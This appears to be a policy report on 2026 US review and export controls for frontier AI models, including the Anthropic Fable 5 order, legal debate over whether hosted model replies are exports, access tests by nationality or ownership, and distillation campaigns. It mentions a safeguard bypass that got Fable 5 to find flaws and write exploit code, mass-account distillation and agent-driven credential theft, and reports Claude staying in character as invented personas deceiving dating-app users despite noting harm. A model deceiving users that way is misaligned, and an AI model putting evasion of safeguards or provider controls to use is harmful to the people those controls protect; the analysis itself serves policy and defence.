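Administration staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation did not learn what the framework contained. It was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

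Hiding the benchmark may be justified, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. This is a much weaker reason to hide how officials select partners. A hospital or bank can't cheat by learning, for example, that it needs a security team of a certain size, and it can't prepare an application without such information.

By September, companies were competing for trusted partner status. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that this status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers had largely missed the preview of the framework, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling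 for the framework to be published.

The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), or by mid-October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, outsiders still did not know on 13 October which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

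### Astra and the releases of the autumn

OpenAI's next major model faced fewer obstacles, even though the company considered it more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that Astra, given suitable tools, could break into many well-defended systems with little human help.

Altman confirmed before the launch that Astra had completed the government's voluntary review, according to *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Completes Voluntary U.S. Government Safety Review*. The tone was warmer this time, with AInauten, an AI news site, quoting Altman calling the review a "productive process".

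OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it within days. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that business customers could use it through Amazon's cloud service from 8 September. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

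The first organisations therefore had exclusive access to Astra for at most five days, compared with 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The period was probably shorter because the government finished its review before the launch and OpenAI had removed the riskiest functions from the public version. The order may also have mattered less than OpenAI's own safety rules, because the company had already slowed the release to add testing. Because the threshold is classified, the public record does not show whether Astra counted as a covered frontier model.

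The companies continued to release their strongest cyber models in tiers. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber or Mythos 5.2, both released in November, apply to the company that makes the model. CNBC's sources may still have been right about later releases, because a company can pass its list of applicants to officials, as OpenAI did with its list of partners in June.

On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The news raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the people who test a model answer to the people who want it restricted or released, outsiders have less reason to believe that the decision is based on the test results.

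### Is participation voluntary in practice?

Some critics predicted that the voluntary process would become mandatory in practice. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing. But he also warned, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that secret benchmarks and federal determinations could turn the process into a "de facto gatekeeping regime".

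By 26 June, others thought this had happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing users company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." The left-leaning Center for American Progress later called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

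The critics' main evidence is the export order against Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress calls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". The center also argues that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The Anthropic case does not prove this, because the government cited national security and the framework did not exist yet, so Anthropic could not have refused to join it. But every other developer saw the government force two models off the market within days of their launch, which gives them good reason to agree to later requests even if no one mentions export controls.

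The companies' own statements are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, which explains how the model returned to the market, promises closer work with the government on pre-release testing, information sharing and research. A company might write this whether it welcomed the collaboration or felt it had no choice. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to take part. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to gain closer security cooperation with federal agencies, but also to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models.

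OpenAI agreed to what the government wanted for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. These cases show that the government can delay a release by asking, at least when the developer is a large American company with other business before the government. But they leave open whether a developer would face consequences if it refused a request and released its model anyway.

A formal licensing law might protect developers better than the present arrangement does. Such laws usually require the government to publish its criteria and explain any refusal, and the applicant can challenge the refusal in court. Under the present arrangement, a company that agrees to a request has no official decision to challenge, and a business left off a partner list may not find out why. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election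 but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Officials would have to defend such a choice only if someone discovered it. The order's stated aim of protecting critical infrastructure would make the choice awkward to defend, although "secure innovation" is a broad phrase.

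## Can access be restricted by nationality or country?

To keep foreigners off a hosted model, a government needs the host to identify which users are foreign. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict access by citizenship. Anthropic had no way to determine users' citizenship, so it turned off two models for everyone. Two weeks later the government approved a list of organisations that could use one of the models, and four days after that it lifted all restrictions.

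### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would now need a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, and would face penalties for doing so without one.

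Under US export rules, a person is foreign if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle as well as a customer in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Within hours the company shut off both models, though older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model.

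### Two accounts of the bypass

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and from unnamed officials. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened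 its own defences, a concern that no repair to Fable's safeguards would have met.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the letter "did not provide specific details". Based on what officials had told it, the company believed that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for this in an essay days earlier. But the company wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

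Anthropic then tested its claim about other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the original report, so either could have repeated the tests. Anthropic says that government testers examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both sets were extremely strong.

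Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the dispute to two views of when a government should restrict a model. Anthropic's argument depends on the view that it should do so only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. By that standard, restricting Fable achieved little, because an attacker could get the same code from Haiku. The other view is that a government should restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks this view is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. This approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could apply to nearly every frontier model. Commerce never said which approach it was taking.

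A nationality rule is an odd response to a faulty safeguard, because a bypass works as well for a criminal in Chicago as for one in Moscow. The rule would make more sense if officials mainly feared a foreign government. Hoefer mentions a report that they were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, but that report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

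### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic said it shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Suppose a software company in Ohio has ten programmers, one of them an Indian citizen on a work visa. They use another American company's coding tool, and the tool sends their requests to Fable 5 through a cloud platform. Anthropic may see only that a request came from the toolmaker's account. The toolmaker knows the Ohio company as a customer, and the Ohio company knows its employee's immigration status from its hiring records. To comply with the order, Anthropic would have needed to receive that information through two other businesses with each request.

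Automated software makes this even harder. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools and agents that might call the restricted models on behalf of a foreign employee or contractor, and for products that switch automatically to the newest model. When an agent runs overnight on a schedule written by a team of mixed nationalities, it is unclear whose nationality the company should check.

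The identity checks that AI companies already use would not have been enough either. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, whom the order did not bar. Anthropic would have had to collect immigration documents from a large share of its users, and it described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

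### From citizenship to a list of names

On 26 June, Commerce allowed a partial release. Lutnick wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees.

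This replaced the citizenship test with a list of organisations. An Indian programmer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5, while an American at a company not on it could not. Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to, which it already knew for the partners it had vetted. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the order might keep some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards away from the model, and the exemption for Anthropic's own staff removed that problem.

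Anthropic described the approved organisations as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month. Lutnick mentioned no change for Fable 5, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That order is defensible if the danger depends on who uses a model, because Commerce knew who the Mythos users were.

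The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The classifier Anthropic added to block Amazon's technique also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement inconvenienced programmers everywhere. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June only a set of US organisations had it back, and Anthropic was still discussing the others with the government.

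### Is a model's reply an export?

The dispute ended without settling whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. The answer depends on three steps in the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

Commerce began with an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check public lists to see whether a product needs a licence for a given country, but this kind of letter lets Commerce tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually involves. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

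Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of legal basis for the letter strange. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It did not explain which of these uses the models made possible, or why the rule should apply to a Canadian. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits an AI model better.

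A licence requirement covers only exports. Sending a copy of the model's weights to Toronto would clearly be an export, but an export can also happen inside the United States. When someone there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in California who shows a French colleague the secret design of a controlled machine is treated as exporting the design to France.

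The hardest step is deciding whether a hosted model's reply releases anything of this kind. The Harvard essay argues that it does not, for these reasons:

- In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Merely having potential access to it, or seeing an item briefly, isn't necessarily enough. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the design.
- Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by a Washington law firm, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the department reaffirmed in 2014. It took a similar view of foreigners who use software on a US server, provided they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.
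- The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might argue that foreigners can copy a model by distillation. But if laborious reconstruction doesn't turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model's replies.

The argument from object code is the weakest of these. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories use distillation, copying its models' abilities by querying them at scale, so Commerce could present this as a practical danger. But it would support limiting customers who send enormous numbers of queries more than banning foreigners from sending even one.

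The essay also says that Anthropic might rely on an exception for software that has already spread widely. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because if a reply reveals too little of the model to count as a release, millions of replies have hardly published the model either.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority at least plausible on its face. Of the three things he says Commerce might have been controlling, the weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers. Fable's individual answers are arguably covered too. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable explained how to build one, the explanation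 could be controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received it.

Rozenshtein is much less sure about the last possibility, that any remote use of the model is an export. He notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. The government would therefore have to defend a total ban as a precaution, by showing that Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

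He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, while the Harvard essay came later and could use the text. Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement on the two models without mentioning particular outputs or which controlled items they might help someone build. The theory about outputs is therefore harder to apply to this order, though a more carefully written letter might succeed. Despite their headlines, both analyses doubt that using a hosted model is an export. The order's legal basis was weakest against the foreign customers it was meant to stop. It was firmest against Anthropic's own researchers, where the order was least useful.

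Sanctions law would not have been a simple substitute. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers.

### The lawsuit of 23 June

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model. In its complaint, it argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export regulations, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

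The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access. Courts normally don't decide disputes that have ended, and there appears to be no ruling on the merits, so Commerce could try the same theory again. A developer that received another such letter would have to obey it immediately and could challenge it only afterwards, while its models remained switched off.

### Congress and Commerce on remote use

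The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would remove much of the doubt by letting Commerce require licences for remote use. The act defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

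The bill's definition is broad enough to cover model weights on a server, although members of Congress have mostly discussed the bill as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. The definition also doesn't require the user to be abroad, so a foreign student in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia would seem to fit it. It includes negligent as well as deliberate access, so a host might have to do more than ask customers to tick a box. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their economic effects, but wouldn't need the committees' approval.

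The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026. Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

An earlier attempt to control models was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It added a control that would have restricted sending the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad, but would not have affected customers who only received a model's answers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights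 nevertheless stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, so in June 2026 Commerce had a category made for model weights and chose not to use it.

On the same day in November, Commerce also adopted a rule on remote access to chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Existing data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

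Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Commerce adds together the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several of them.

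This rule only narrows the cloud exception. Commerce still ties the licence to moving a physical chip or changing its use, so it does not have to decide whether a model's reply is an export. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia to train a model, but one that sends a few questions to an American chatbot falls far below the threshold.

### Citizenship, location, ownership or a list

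The June order and the November rule used different tests for who counts as foreign. Governments and developers have four main options:

| Test | What the host has to verify | Whom it wrongly excludes | Whom it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Each user's nationality and immigration status, including people behind a shared account | Foreign staff of trusted companies; allies; foreign safety researchers | Citizens who work for a hostile government; domestic criminals |
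| Location | The country where each request really starts | Travellers; dissidents and ordinary users in a barred country | Foreign agents in a permitted country; users who disguise their location |
| Ownership | The company's headquarters, shareholders and ultimate parent | Harmless subsidiaries of companies in a barred country | Firms with hidden owners; independent firms that resell access |
| Named entities | That the account belongs to a listed organisation and stays under its control | Any suitable organisation that nobody put on the list | Dishonest employees of a listed organisation |

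A citizenship test requires the host to collect more personal information than any other access test, yet its result is the least useful for judging risk. The June order, for example, put a British hospital in the same category as a Russian intelligence service. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, was astonished that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

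Developers have long preferred to restrict access by location because they can check it easily. OpenAI offers its services only in listed countries, and in June 2024 it warned developers that it would block API traffic from elsewhere, including China. A host can compare the apparent origin of a request with the customer's phone number, billing address and payment card. These checks catch most ordinary users, but a determined user can route traffic through a permitted country or use an intermediary there. Location rules therefore work most reliably against people who aren't trying to evade them.

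Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) explains that companies in barred regions such as China had kept using Anthropic's models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore stopped serving any company majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in those regions, wherever the company operates.

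An ownership threshold can give different results depending on how ownership is counted. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up there, multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the start-up, which is below half. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so a test based on control would treat the start-up as Chinese. If two unrelated Chinese investors each own 30% of another start-up, they hold more than half between them, but neither is its parent. A test based on combined ownership would exclude this company, while Commerce's test of headquarters and ultimate parent might let it through. The host also has to find out who the shareholders are, which can be difficult where company registers are private, and check again when shares change hands.

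Commerce softened its ownership test by considering what the chips are used for. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, so a Chinese retailer can still rent chips for them. The bureau also combined ownership with location. It now requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

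A list of approved organisations is the easiest test for a host to apply, but the hardest to apply fairly. The June list let Anthropic restore service within days because officials had already decided whom to trust. It left out every organisation they had not considered or not yet reached, including the foreign Glasswing partners. A list of banned organisations admits some that should be excluded, because a newly registered company won't be on it.

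For a very dangerous capability with a few hundred users, a list of approved organisations is probably the best of the four options, because the host can vet each one. Such a list can't work for a public model. The host of a public model can realistically combine location checks with ownership checks on its larger business customers, and should expect to miss some of the people it most wants to exclude.

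### China's draft controls

China is considering a rule that avoids the problem of identifying users. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that developers have already made public, an important exemption for China's many open-weight models.

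Under the draft, a Chinese developer could let a bank in Brazil send questions to a restricted model on servers in China, but would come under the controls if it installed the same model in a data centre in São Paulo. The developer needs to know only where it is sending the model, not anyone's citizenship. This is close to the position Commerce held on hosted software from 2009 until the June order. It is almost the reverse of the order, which barred foreigners from using models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers.

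The two governments were also trying to prevent different things. Commerce feared what foreigners might do with the model's answers. China's deployment rule mainly protects the technology, by keeping the weights where the developer can guard them and can cut off a customer's access. It does little to stop a foreigner from using a hosted model in an attack, although the ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims. Chinese companies can still sell to foreign customers, except those that need the model on servers in their own country, for example because of data protection laws.

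The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect.

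## Which actors do access rules reach, and which do they miss?

Providers enforce access rules by limiting, monitoring or closing accounts, so the rules constrain people only as far as the provider can connect them to the right account. Some actors share an account or use many to avoid being identified, and others don't need an account at all.

| Actor | What the provider can see | What it can do | What escapes it |
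|---|---|---|---|
| Identified customer | The account, payments, volume and usually the text | Limit, question or suspend the customer | The purpose; use of other providers |
| Person with false or multiple identities | Each account, and any signs that link them | Demand proof of identity; ban linked accounts | The real person; total use across unlinked accounts |
| Firm that resells or embeds the model | One business account and its requests | Set contract terms; cut off the firm | The end users, and what the product tells them |
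| AI agent acting for a customer | Its requests, including those to use tools | Refuse a request; stop the agent by suspending the account | What the agent does on other systems; who set its goal |
| Organisation copying outputs | Similar requests across many accounts | Block requests, ban accounts, make outputs less useful | Answers already collected, or bought from others |
| Thief of weights | Perhaps the break-in | Secure the weights beforehand | All later use |
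| State that runs its own models | Nothing | Nothing | All use |
| The developer itself | Whatever it chooses to record | Whatever rules it sets for itself | Outsiders see only what the company or the law lets them see |

Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model is as far beyond the provider's control as a thief of weights.

### Several parties behind one account

A firm that builds a product on a model can mislead its users even if no single request looks wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps on Claude and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks in April, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like ordinary role play. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's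 reasoning mentioned the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character.

A reseller hides the user as well as the product. One account in the same report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Closing such an account cuts off all its users without identifying any of them.

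Sometimes users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If so, those customers were using a model whose provider had barred Moonshot, and they had no way to find out.

Providers also differ on whether they serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic refuses to. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). This is legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba can therefore be an identified customer of one American developer while another accuses it of using false accounts.

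Usage metering attributes activity to the wrong party when someone uses a stolen API key. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and the meter would have attributed the attacks to the company that owned the key.

Agents shorten the time a provider has to react. When the same network stole from a software supplier, AI agents did nearly all of the work and took sign-in credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A host can stop an agent by refusing its requests, but it has much less control over the systems the agent acts on. Of the four providers Ansari studied, only OpenAI clearly supplied its own isolated environment for agents to work in. The others mostly gave customers guidance on building one.

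### Twenty tools against twelve adversaries

The readiness ratings in Ansari's taxonomy assume that everyone who runs a model follows the rules. Ansari drops that assumption in a separate analysis, which rates each of the twenty tools as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against twelve kinds of adversary. These are defined by capability (low, medium or high) and by role. The developer trains the model, the deployer runs it and serves it to others, the user sends requests, and the fine-tuner retrains it or builds software around it.

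The number of adequate tools falls quickly as users and deployers become more capable:

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Providers designed output filters and rate limits to stop misbehaving users, so the high figure for less capable users is expected. These safeguards are less likely to stop an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal group, which has the resources to keep probing them.

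Deployers are harder to control because they operate most of the tools themselves. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn off the filter and falsify the usage count. Only trusted hardware and cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls remain adequate against a medium-capability deployer, and both depend less on the deployer's honesty.

Of the 20 tools Ansari assesses, 17 are inadequate against a state that deploys models itself, and three offer partial protection: trusted hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits. Ansari includes rate limits because even such a state would have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. Rate limits might therefore constrain a state selling an AI service abroad, but they wouldn't constrain a military project that runs on the government's own chips.

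In the analysis, 45 of the 60 ratings for developers are "not applicable", because the tools take effect when somebody uses a model and the developer acts before that. Fine-tuners can train a model to ignore its built-in safeguards, but controls outside the weights, such as separate screening software or the power to suspend an account, can still work as long as the model stays on the provider's platform.

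These counts are a rough guide, since having thirteen adequate tools doesn't mean that 65% of attacks are stopped. Ansari also usually rated the best available version of each tool, reasoning that a regulator could require it. Until a regulator does, an attacker can look for the provider with the weakest version.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

An organisation that wants to distil a model needs a large volume of outputs, but it can collect them through many accounts. In 2026, Google reported a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In February of that year, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts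 (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through another 28.8 million exchanges, according to a letter reported by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September, it had raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million between May and July, and attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot in the same months. It also accused DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

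On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the internal working that the company withholds from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it had fully disrupted the campaign.

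Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives the average use per account:

| Accused organisation and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Period not published |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
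| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's case, partly attributed to Moonshot, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

Most of the companies' figures are rounded, so the averages are approximate. The averages also hide variation between accounts. Some accounts probably did far more than others, and any that the provider banned early would have been active for only part of the period.

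Even so, several of these averages would not stand out in an ordinary user's history. If each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, 26 exchanges a day would produce 52,000 tokens. The lowest limit Ansari recorded in May, 8,000 output tokens a minute, would have allowed that many in six and a half minutes.

A much lower limit wouldn't have solved the problem. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day between April and June. With a cap of c exchanges per account per day, it would have needed

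640,000 ÷ c

accounts to continue at the same rate. A cap of 26 would have required almost as many accounts as it had. A cap of ten would have required 64,000, and it would also have stopped a student halfway through an evening's homework. Whether the campaign could have found the extra accounts depends on how hard they were to open, so a limit does more when each new account needs a real identity check.

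The Zhipu accounts and the busiest Alibaba ones are easier to notice by volume. An account with 860 exchanges a day sends a request about every 100 seconds around the clock, which suggests software. But providers expect business customers to use software, and a programmer's agent could easily send as many requests.

A provider learns far more if it can link the accounts. If linked, the accounts in the Alibaba campaign would have looked like one enormous customer. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of similar requests. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. OpenAI found its 4,000 users because their requests fitted a pattern. Each user made only two requests a day, so OpenAI would hardly have found them by volume alone. OpenAI doesn't know whether all of this activity came from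 the same operation.

To link thousands of low-volume accounts, a provider usually needs to know who pays for them, where their traffic comes from or what their users request, and strict privacy terms limit some of this information.

A company can train on a model's answers without having an account that the provider could link to it, because the provider can't control who buys copies of answers it has delivered. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. According to Anthropic, the vendors had obtained the conversations from intermediaries through which other people used Claude. Those people may have been honest users who stayed within every limit.

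### What the accused companies and their critics reply

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and US officials accused the company of building it by distilling American models. The main public reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce, which said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also called them a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The Georgetown University research centre that translated the statement pointed out that the ministry both denied the practice and called it widespread in both countries.

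*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers outside the Chinese government also doubted the claims, citing the lack of evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI sided with the companies in a joint advisory (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

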